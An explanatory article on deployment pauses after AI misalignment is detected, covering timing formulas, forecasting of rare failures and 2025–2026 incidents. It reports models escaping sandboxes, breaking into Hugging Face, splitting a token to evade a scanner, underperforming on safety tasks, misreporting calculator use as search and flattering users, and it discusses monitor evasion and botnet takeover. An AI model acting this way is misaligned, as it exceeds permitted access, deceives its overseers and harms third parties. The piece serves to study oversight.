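# Deployment pauses in response to detected misalignment in AI systems

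## What a deployment pause is and the argument for it

A deployment pause temporarily stops or sharply restricts the use of an artificial intelligence (AI) model after someone finds it acting against the intentions of its developers or users. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, carried out such a pause in 2026, as its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts. It had given some staff access to an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods, and the model behaved in ways that the company's tests had not captured. In one case, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on asked for an upload to the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain it, and made the upload.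 OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, retrained the model, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

The idea predates the case by a few years. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) borrowed it from cybersecurity, where firms prepare for their defences to fail, and proposed responses ranging from blocking individual users to shutting a model down. Whether a pause works depends mainly on timing, because someone has to detect the misbehaviour, decide that it is serious and stop the model before the damage becomes permanent.

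### Misalignment, misuse, error and capability

A model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers or users did not intend. In the GitHub upload, the model pursued a legitimate aim by illegitimate means. AI also causes harm in other ways, which call for other remedies.

In misuse, the bad intent belongs to a person. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of a hacker who uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure. The system does what its user asks, and the developer can respond by cutting off that user. Solving misalignment does not solve misuse, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

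An ordinary error involves no bad intent by the AI or anyone else. In another example from Shah and colleagues, an AI agent running a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes an outage. They expect normal engineering practice, such as testing and staged rollout, to deal with most such cases. Finally, a dangerous capability is an ability that a model could use to cause harm, even if it never does, such as the ability to find unknown flaws in software. Capability matters to misalignment because it determines how much harm a misaligned model can do. A strong model that disregards a restriction can cause a security breach, while a weak model doing the same would only be a nuisance.

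The line between misalignment and error is the hardest to draw. Shah and colleagues use "misalignment" only when the system "knowingly" causes harm against the developer's intent, though they interpret "knowingly" broadly enough to include an "instinctive" bias left by training. The definition above is broader because it doesn't depend on what the model knew. This makes it more practical for decisions about pausing, since staff can establish that a model got around a restriction well before they can establish what it knew. Misalignment is a natural ground for a pause because the fault lies in the model itself, so every session with that model may carry it and banning a particular user will not remove it.

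### The stages of a model's life

Misalignment can be detected at several points between an AI system's first training run and its everyday use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development and deployment into six stages, which overlap in practice.

Developers build and run an AI system in six stages. They first collect and clean data. In pre-training, the model acquires broad knowledge by processing billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, partly by rewarding wanted outputs and penalising unwanted ones. Developers alternate post-training with tests until they are satisfied with the results. Next they build the model into a usable system, with a chat interface, content filters, web access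 or software that lets it plan and use tools. A system that pursues a goal with such tools is an AI agent. In the fifth stage, deployment, developers put the system to use. In the sixth, they monitor and update it.

Developers can detect some misalignment during training or evaluation. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases it had found at those stages, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). One unreleased research model had inserted instructions into its own notes to disregard its normal constraints. In another case an agent uploaded files to the internet, without asking the user, because it needed a web page to cite. A developer who catches such behaviour this early can hold the model back before any customer depends on it.

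Tests before deployment do not catch everything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. It also notes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use (evaluation awareness), so good behaviour in a test may not be representative. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that short tests may miss what happens once a model has long-term goals, conflicting instructions or tools.

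Deployment can be internal or external. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. External deployment makes it available to customers or the public. The same paper argues that the most advanced systems will generally be used internally first, and that some may never be released. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), systems used internally often have fewer safeguards, and some are "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. They may also have powers that customers' chatbots lack, such as writing to experimental code, launching training runs and directing other AI systems, so a misaligned model could do a great deal of damage. Internal use doesn't produce the user complaints, press coverage and independent research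 that external use does, so regulators and the public learn of a problem only if the company discloses it.

After external release, the range of situations widens again. Hannah Sheahan of OpenAI writes in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026) that some failures inevitably appear only once a model is exposed to the full variety of real use. O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons for this. Risk assessment methods are immature, and some interactions with other systems exist only outside the laboratory. A deceptive model might also behave well until it has passed its tests. The deployed system also changes as users attach new tools to it and developers ship updates, sometimes without repeating the original assessment.

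Whether a developer can pause a model depends on how the model was released. The developer can close access to a model that customers reach through its own website or programming interface. Once the developer publishes the weights, the numerical values that encode what the model has learned, anyone can download and run a copy, and no one can recall it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore limit their proposals to models whose access someone still controls.

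### What stops and what continues

News reports use the word "pause" for several different measures.

| Measure | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment pause | Use of a particular model, inside the developer, outside it or both | Other models; testing and repair of the paused one |
| Rollback | Use of the newest version | The service, running on an earlier version |
| Withheld release | A planned launch | Testing, internal use and models already on the market |
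| Training pause | Some or all training runs | Use of existing models |
| General moratorium | Development of the most advanced models at all developers | Use of existing models |

A general moratorium is broader than the other kinds of pause and does not depend on a finding about any particular model. Alaga and Schuett (2023) distinguish the scheme in *Coordinated pausing* from a moratorium on the second point. Under their proposal, a developer whose model fails a test stops training and deploying it, restricts access to similar models already in use and holds back related research. Other developers then do the same. The tests are for dangerous capabilities rather than misalignment, although they note that many of the same considerations apply to tests of alignment.

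Several of these measures were taken in 2026, often in combination. In August OpenAI paused training of its upcoming model Astra for two weeks and kept a larger run on hold. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", in remarks reproduced by the newsletter thezvi. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links a second training pause, in September, to an incident on 20 September in which a research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of internet address look-ups. At the end of that month the company halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* includes in its list of incidents.

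On 30 November, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced three measures. It held back the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that it had also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that no safety incident had caused the training delay, which makes it a precaution rather than a response to detected misalignment. In the same essay, quoted by KTVU, he argued that the industry should slow down but called stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable". A person can thus support one kind of pause and reject another, and evidence about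 one kind does not necessarily apply to another.

In all these cases the developer made the decision. In a forced pause, a public authority orders the developer to suspend a model.

### The six premises

One argument for deployment pauses is that if no set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, some misalignment will surface only in use, and developers need a way to respond. OpenAI drew this lesson from its long-running model. A pause can also be reversed, while some of the harms a model might cause cannot, so pausing by mistake should usually do less harm than carrying on by mistake. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed with a related principle, that laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

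A pause works as this argument claims only if six conditions hold. Someone must notice the misalignment, there must be enough evidence to justify a pause, someone must have the authority to order it, and it must cover the systems that could cause the harm. If any of these four conditions fails, the pause does not prevent the harm. The repair must also work, and the reactions of others must not undo the benefit. If either of these fails, the pause may prevent the harm only for a time.

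1. **Misaligned behaviour appears, and someone notices it, before irreversible harm.** Two intervals count here: detection time, from the first misaligned act to the moment someone notices it, and response time, from that moment until the stop takes effect. Together they must be shorter than the time to irreversible harm, meaning damage that stopping the model can no longer undo. Otherwise the pause can prevent a repetition but not the original damage. The GitHub upload is a mild illustration. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, yet other participants had already seen the method and went on to use it in their own entries.

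2. **The evidence is strong enough to act on.** An alarm is not a finding. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, states that a flag means an agent's actions need review and does not establish that the agent disobeyed. Evidence can also be real and still hard to read. OpenAI researchers noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist when it worked on safety research, according to the company's account as quoted by thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. On otherwise matched coding tasks the model met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria under a safety framing and about 16% under a framing about capabilities. The company's monitors had not flagged the behaviour as misalignment, and Marcus Williams, whose comment the newsletter reprints, saw no evidence that the underperformance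 was strategic. If evidence usually looks like this, developers must either pause often on weak grounds, until staff and customers stop taking pauses seriously, or wait for proof that may come too late.

3. **Someone has both the power and the will to stop the model.** Power means technical control and the authority to use it; published weights remove the first, and an unclear chain of command can remove the second. Will is a separate matter. O'Brien and colleagues list reputational, financial and legal risks that discourage a company from withdrawing its own product, and customers who have built services on a model will resist losing it. Without this premise, detection yields only a record of a problem that continues.

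4. **The stop removes the hazard.** Switching off a model does not reverse what it has already done. An internal system that can alter code, start training runs and call on other systems, as Kwon and Casper describe, may leave changes behind that outlast its own suspension. Copies may be running elsewhere. An earlier version restored in a rollback may share the flaw, and withdrawing a model from customers does nothing about its use by the developer's own staff. Where any of this applies, a pause creates a false sense of safety, and the people in charge may relax their guard while the danger persists.

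5. **The time gained yields a fix and a justified restart.** Developers have to find the cause, correct it and show that the correction works. The last step is treacherous, because training can suppress the signs of a fault and leave the fault in place. Shah and colleagues warn that using a monitor's verdicts as a training signal could lead a system to hide bad behaviour instead of losing it. A developer without a reliable fix faces a choice between a pause with no end and a restart on hope. In the worst case the model returns with the same tendency and fewer visible symptoms, which makes the next detection slower.

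6. **The reactions of competitors and governments do not cancel the gain.** A company that withdraws a model may lose ground to rivals who take less care, a problem that O'Brien and colleagues expect to persist without cooperation across the industry. Customers might simply move to another model with the same defect. Amodei's objection to a halt in AI development, that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, applies the same reasoning to countries. Governments could also weaken the case for pausing by their own response: if disclosing a fault brings heavy penalties, developers have a reason to look less hard for faults or to keep quiet about them. Should this premise fail, a pause could be entirely sound for the model in question and still leave the world no safer.

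## How detection time compares with time to harm

The first of the six premises amounts to a condition on timing:

detection time + response time < time to irreversible harm

Both sides start counting at the model's first misaligned act.

Response time has three parts. Staff confirm that the flagged act took place and was misaligned, someone with authority decides whether to pause, and engineers stop the model by closing access and ending sessions already running. The examples below allow five days for all three. If confirming took three days, deciding one and a half, and stopping the model half a day, better engineering could save at most half a day. Most of the time saved would have to come from quicker investigation and a clearer chain of command.

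Developers can also stop a system before confirming a problem. The monitor that OpenAI built for its long-running model can halt a session on suspicion and alert the user, who reviews what happened and resumes the work if the alarm was false. This causes needless interruptions, which OpenAI has been trying to reduce since the first, deliberately cautious version. Halting one session causes little disruption, but few developers would withdraw a model from all its users over a single unexamined flag, so a full pause still has to wait for someone to confirm the problem and decide.

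### How large a test has to be

Ideally a developer finds the fault before release. Let p be the share of sessions in which a model misbehaves, where a session is one conversation or one agent task. If the sessions are independent, the chance that n of them pass without a misaligned act is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, this must fall to 5%, which happens when np reaches ln 20, or just under 3. The tester therefore needs about 3/p sessions.

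If a behaviour occurs in 1 session in 100,000, a test needs about 300,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of including at least one instance. A test of 10,000 sessions has only about a 9.5% chance (1 − e^(−0.1)).

By the same rule, a tester who sees 10,000 clean sessions can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 3 in 10,000. At a million public sessions a day, a model just under that limit would commit about 300 misaligned acts daily. These figures assume that the tester recognises every misaligned act. If the tester misses half of them, the 300,000 sessions needed become 600,000.

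Automation makes tests of this size feasible. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent conversations with an older model, removes that model's last answer and has the candidate model write a new one. AI graders then count the misbehaviour. The company analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments, and its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. But it does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and it warns that a million-sample run would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. The formula gives such a run the same 9.5% chance of catching the failure as before. The threshold was higher still for new kinds of misalignment. In the paper behind the method, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*,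 Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) set the detectable rate in advance at about 0.003%, or 1 in 33,000, which is three times the rate of a new behaviour that occurs 1 in 100,000 times.

### From launch to the first flag

Some faults will therefore get through, and monitoring has to catch them in use. With N sessions a day, the model commits N·p misaligned acts a day on average. The monitor examines a share c of the sessions (its coverage) and flags a share r of the misaligned acts in them (its recall), which gives N·p·c·r correct flags a day. If they arrive at random and at a steady average rate, the mean wait from launch to the first one is

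1/(N·p·c·r) days.

The table applies this to a behaviour with p = 1 in 100,000, both in a public release with light monitoring and in use by a small group of the developer's staff, where the monitor checks everything.

| | Public use | Limited internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions a day (N) | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Coverage (c) | 0.1 | 1 |
| Recall (r) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Misaligned acts a day | 10 | 0.02 |
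| Mean time from launch to first flag | 2 days | 100 days |
| Expected misaligned acts up to the first flag | 20 | 2 |
| Further acts during a five-day response | 50 | 0.1 |
| Expected total before the stop | 70 | 2.1 |

Each misaligned act has a probability c·r of being flagged, so it takes 1/(c·r) acts on average to get the first flag, including the flagged act. This average does not depend on the amount of traffic or how rare the behaviour is. With ten times as many sessions, the first flag comes ten times sooner on average, but after the same number of acts. The actual number varies widely. In public use, there is about a one in twenty chance that 58 acts pass before the monitor flags any.

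Traffic matters again once the response begins, because the model keeps running while people confirm and decide. In public use, 50 more acts occur during the five-day response, more than twice as many as before the flag. A monitor with full coverage and full recall would lower the total from 70 to 51. Halving the response time to two and a half days would lower it from 70 to 45 with the same monitor. At high volume, a developer may gain more from deciding faster than from improving the monitor. In the small internal group, the response adds almost no acts, and the total depends almost entirely on recall.

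### What staged release gains

On these figures, a developer can expect about two misaligned acts before it pauses deployment if it starts with limited internal use, compared with 70 if it launches publicly. This difference is the main argument for releasing a model in stages. OpenAI says limited, monitored access let it find faults in its long-running model before more people used it.

The drawback is the 100-day wait. A month of internal use at this volume gives only a 26% chance of a flag, and few developers will wait the roughly 300 days needed for a 95% chance. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, while Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. The purpose is to slow AI's improvement of itself, and finding faults is at most a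 side benefit. Still, if staff used such a model for other work during the wait, at the volume in the table, a fault at 1 in 100,000 would have about a 13% chance of drawing a flag within 14 days and about a 59% chance within 90 days.

The formula measures time from launch, but detection time starts at the first misaligned act. In public use, that act comes 0.1 days after launch on average, which leaves a detection time of 1.9 days. In the smaller internal deployment, it comes after 50 days, and detection takes another 50.

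How much detection time matters depends on how soon the harm becomes irreversible. Suppose that a single act, such as a hidden change to a company's code, becomes irreversible after 30 days. If the response takes five days, 25 days remain for detection. In public use, a flag within that time is almost certain. In internal use, the monitor has a 50% chance of catching the first act immediately, but if it misses, the next misaligned act may be weeks away, so the overall chance of a flag in time is only about 61%. If the harm instead becomes irreversible in barely more than five days, only an immediate flag on the first act leaves enough time to respond. The chance of that is higher in internal use, at 50%, than in public use, at 5%.

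An intermediate stage avoids much of this trade-off. With 20,000 sessions a day and full coverage, the first flag comes after ten days on average, three acts are expected before the stop, and the chance of catching the 30-day harm rises to about 96%. On these figures, it is better to grow in several steps, with full monitoring for as long as reviewers can manage the workload, than to wait a long time at very low volume and then jump to public release.

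### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that sessions are independent and that each has the same chance of misalignment. Real sessions can share a cause, such as a faulty update or an unusual instruction that many users copy, and agents can influence one another, as they did in the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Suppose that misaligned acts in public use still average ten a day over the long run but come in bursts of 100, about one burst every ten days. The monitor will almost certainly flag something in the first burst, but by then the model will have committed about 100 misaligned acts instead of 20. Small tests also become less reliable, because they are likely to fall between bursts and find no misaligned acts.

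Counting sessions is a poor way to measure the risk of long-running agents, because sessions can differ so much in length. Counting hours instead may not solve the problem. OpenAI's models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which suggests that the risk per hour rises as a run goes on. A 100-hour task may therefore carry more than 100 times the risk of a one-hour task, and short tests would understate that risk however many a developer runs. Monitors can also catch a smaller share of misaligned acts later in a run. When a scanner blocked OpenAI's long-running model from using an access token, the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. A monitor that misses half of all misaligned acts may miss nearly all of those that follow a blocked attempt.

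The rate of misbehaviour is also unlikely to be constant. Williams and colleagues found that it often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. Their largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and observed 35.2, a 21-fold difference. They attribute most of this error to imperfect imitation of the live system, and estimate that with a perfect imitation their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

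In the public-use example, an error of that size hardly affects the number of acts before the first flag, because that number does not depend on p. But it greatly affects how many occur during the response. Five days would bring 85 further cases at the predicted rate and 1,760 at the observed rate. A developer who plans a slow response because the forecast is low can therefore badly underestimate the number of further cases, even if the monitor works exactly as planned.

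The most harmful assumption to get wrong is that the model behaves the same whether or not it is being watched. Suppose a model could recognise examined sessions, an ability related to evaluation awareness, and in those sessions held back nine times out of ten when it would otherwise misbehave. In public use, the first flag would come after 20 days, and the expected number of misaligned acts up to then would rise from 20 to about 180. In the internal stage, where the monitor examines every session, the model would misbehave a tenth as often, so the wait for a flag would grow to 1,000 days. The model would almost certainly pass into wider use before then, and most sessions there go unexamined. If the model never misbehaved in an examined session, no amount of traffic would produce a flag, and the developer would learn of the problem only from the people it harmed.

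### Forecasting failures too rare to see

If developers knew in advance how often a rare behaviour would occur, they could choose the size of each stage accordingly. They can't learn this by counting failures in a test, because a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 100,000 sessions usually doesn't appear in the test at all. Several groups have tried to learn more from the sessions that go well.

A language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, but an ordinary test asks each question once and records a pass or a fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each question's elicitation probability, the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They did this either by asking the question many times or by using the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words. A question that produces a bad answer once in 1,000 attempts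 would almost always pass an ordinary test. Measuring its elicitation probability identifies it as a near miss, which provides information about questions outside the test that are more likely to produce bad answers.

The forecast then extrapolates from the near misses. The researchers convert each elicitation probability P into a score, −log(−log P). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score decreases linearly as the score rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it, which lets them estimate from 1,000 questions how dangerous the worst question in 100,000 will be.

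The method used a sample of 900 questions to forecast the worst one among 90,000. For misuse, mainly requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, 86% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes and models, 72% did. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more serious error because a developer who relies on them may release too widely.

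The same paper includes a test closer to misalignment. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, casting it, for example, as a sales assistant or a medical adviser. They gave it multiple-choice questions on which one answer involved seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying the model's own weights elsewhere. They then forecast how often a set of instructions would lead the model to prefer the misaligned answer, using only samples in which none had done so. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the bell-curve method.

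An elevenfold error is large for planning a release, because a developer who expects the first misaligned act after a month of use might see it within three days or only after most of a year. The study also checked forecasts only for simulated deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the tests, since checking a forecast for billions of queries would have cost too much. The questions in a test and in its simulated deployment came from the same source, so the results do not cover users who change their behaviour or adversaries who adapt. The multiple-choice questions were synthetic, and as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does in an open-ended task. They also propose running the forecast continuously on live traffic to estimate how much longer a deployment can go on at low risk. This may be the most useful version for decisions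 about pausing, because it would warn of rising risk before the first misaligned act.

Later work estimates the probabilities more efficiently. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a technique that creates an unsafe version of the model, in which harmful answers are common enough to study, and then reweights the results to recover their probability in the original model. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses a similar approach and notes that such small probabilities matter because, if more than a billion people ran agents continuously, a one-in-a-billion failure would still occur many times.

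*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates a tiny probability by breaking it into a chain of larger ones. The method finds the prompts that produce the most extreme behaviour, searches nearby for worse ones, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, five rounds reach an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and no round has to find anything rarer than 1 in 10. The method needed as few as 200 queries and worked on commercial models without access to their internals. However, the paper studied excessively long or repetitive answers, which are much easier to score than disobedience. The prompts also come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues caution that the probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use. A developer can use them to help compare two models, but not as the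 p in the formulas above.

### Slow harms and fast ones

Time to irreversible harm, the right-hand side of the condition, varies far more than the left-hand side. Calculator hacking does its harm slowly. Each case misleads one user about where a number came from, but most of the harm is the gradual loss of trust in the model's reports, so a developer who stopped the model after 2,000 cases would probably still prevent most of it. A leak of private data becomes irreversible much sooner, once an outsider copies the file.

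Self-spreading code is faster still, and unlike the other harms, its damage keeps growing after the misaligned act is over. The code breaks into a machine, copies itself there and looks for others. Machines under one attacker's remote control form a botnet. According to the Chinese DoNews column *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* ("How frightening is the 'botnet' Amodei described?", 2026), American, German and Canadian authorities acted in March 2026 against four botnets that had infected more than 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. Mirai, a botnet from a decade earlier, took over large numbers of such devices by trying just 64 combinations of factory-set names and passwords.

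Whether a pause could come in time depends on how fast the infection spreads. If the number of infected machines doubles at a steady pace, growth from one machine to 3 million takes between 21 and 22 doublings. At one doubling a day, this takes about three weeks, so the 6.9 days of detection and response in the public-use example would be quick enough. At one doubling every six hours, it takes 5.4 days, so 6.9 days would be too slow. These speeds are assumptions, and real growth slows as vulnerable machines run out. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI detected the unusual activity three days after the victim had disclosed it, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. In three days, an infection that doubles every six hours would grow about 4,000-fold.

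The most prominent estimate of such damage came from Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). It argued that a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could have caused a catastrophe. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to seize control of the whole internet through a lasting botnet, possibly costing hundreds of billions of dollars. That range is for when the capability might arrive, whereas applying the timing condition requires an estimate of how long a takeover would last from the first misaligned act to irreversible harm.

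Many security specialists doubted the forecast. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, notes that Amodei gave few specifics and that the Hugging Face agents had been running in a hacking test with their safety filters switched off. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify told Sabin that the internet has too many different networks and technologies for a single takeover to be practical. Greg Notch of Expel, another security firm, called the malicious swarm "far-fetched". Others thought a swarm could do great damage without controlling everything. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said agents would only need to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global effect, and that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage. His point seems the stronger one for decisions about pausing, because harm can become irreversible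 long before it affects the whole internet.

The objection most relevant to pauses concerns computing power. An ordinary botnet runs on hijacked devices at almost no cost, but as Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin, an AI swarm needs models and the hardware to run them. If the agents depend on a commercial model, its developer can cut them off. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, argues in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that the most capable models need massive data centres, and that few places in the world could host a runaway copy. In the same article, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, describes how an agent might get round this by obtaining computing time from a cloud provider, after which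 the original developer could no longer turn it off.

If Lee and Thickstun are right, a developer that stops its model also stops the swarm, provided it acts before the agents acquire suitable hardware elsewhere. A response within hours, and perhaps within days, would probably be fast enough. Their argument does not extend to ordinary malicious code that an agent writes and releases, because such code can run without the model. Mirai, for example, ran on cameras and routers with no AI model behind it. Sabin reports that researchers at the security firm Calif have already used AI models to help build a worm that could take over accounts on the messaging service WeChat and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking on a link. Suspending an agent does not slow such a program once it has been released, so detection and response would have to be complete before then. In practice,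 an automatic safeguard has to block the release itself.

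## How long detection took in known incidents

Six incidents from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how long detection takes. Detection is easy to confuse with the later steps of attribution, when the developer establishes that its own model is responsible, and disclosure, when it tells the people affected. All three can be weeks apart, and the victim of an attack may detect it without being able to tell whose model carried it out.

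Details missing from the cited accounts appear in the table as "not published".

| Incident | Date of the act | Who noticed first | Developer knew its model was responsible | Developer first acted | Developer told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update (OpenAI) | 24–25 April 2025 | Users and OpenAI staff, over the same weekend | 27 April | 27 April | 29 April |
| Attack on Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face | 20 July | 19 July | 20 July |
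| Medicare portal access (OpenAI) | 18 June 2026 | Not published | August | Not published | 10 September |
| Test breaches (Anthropic) | From April 2026 | Not published | Not published | Not published | 30 July, publicly |
| Test incident (Google) | May 2026 | Not published | Not published | Not published | September, publicly |
| Training-run incident (OpenAI) | 20 September 2026 | Not published | Not published | Not published | By 25 September, publicly |

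### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something had gone wrong. That night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. They began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later, roughly five days after the rollout began.

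Before launch, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's tests looked good and trial users liked the update. None of the tests used to approve a release measured flattery. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impression, which was correct but vague, and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

It is less clear who noticed first after launch. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints before the rollback, and OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals its staff were watching. ChatGPT's scale probably helped, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts its audience at 500 million people a week, and anyone could see the fault in an ordinary conversation. That scale also meant that a great many people used the faulty version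 in those five days.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on models including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. In the test, an agent must break into software inside a closed environment and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Some tasks had no solution, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. There they copied private code and obtained passwords and access keys.

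The research organisation METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another research group, to examine the records at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to use these methods. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on their search for solutions.

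OpenAI described the long run-up to the attack in a technical report. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent given an impossible task tried and failed to break into an internal server that supplied software packages, in order to reach the internet. On 12 May another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file, and others soon found the note and added their own. By 26 May agents had reached the internet. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using the server as a message board and going online without permission.

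A month later, on 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the server. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and discovered that agents were using the server to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy activity crashed the server. Staff opened a security incident the next day, closed the weaknesses they had found, rebuilt the server and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the incident did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. Agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

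If the first misaligned act was the attempted break-in of 8 May, detection took about 18 days. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, 54 days after detection. The attack began 46 days after staff first saw the behaviour and 14 days after the June alert. Several models were in training during those weeks, so the agents seen in May may not have been versions of the model that later led the attack. But the behaviour was much the same, and staff could have stopped the tests because of it.

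Hugging Face noticed the break-in much faster. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its monitoring system uses a language model to sort security signals, and that a combination of those signals revealed the intrusion. The exact day of detection is uncertain. The disclosure, dated Thursday 16 July, places it "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection at around Saturday 11 July. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes the company's later estimate that the intruders were inside for about two and a half days, so detection took no longer than that. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes any day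 of the week, which suggests that the weekend may have caused some delay.

Hugging Face could not tell whose agents they were. It reported the intrusion to the police and said publicly that it did not know which model was behind it. The safety filters of commercial AI services hampered its investigation by blocking requests that contained real attack code. The company switched to a model it could run on its own computers and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

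OpenAI had not connected the attack with its own tests. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts this on 16 July.) At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

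The breach was traced to OpenAI on 20 July, almost by accident. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted the company to have them cancelled. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them, and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server. The two companies then realised that they were investigating the same incident. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI announced its involvement the next day, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI's monitoring had detected an attack on OpenAI, but Hugging Face's records were needed to reveal the attack on Hugging Face.

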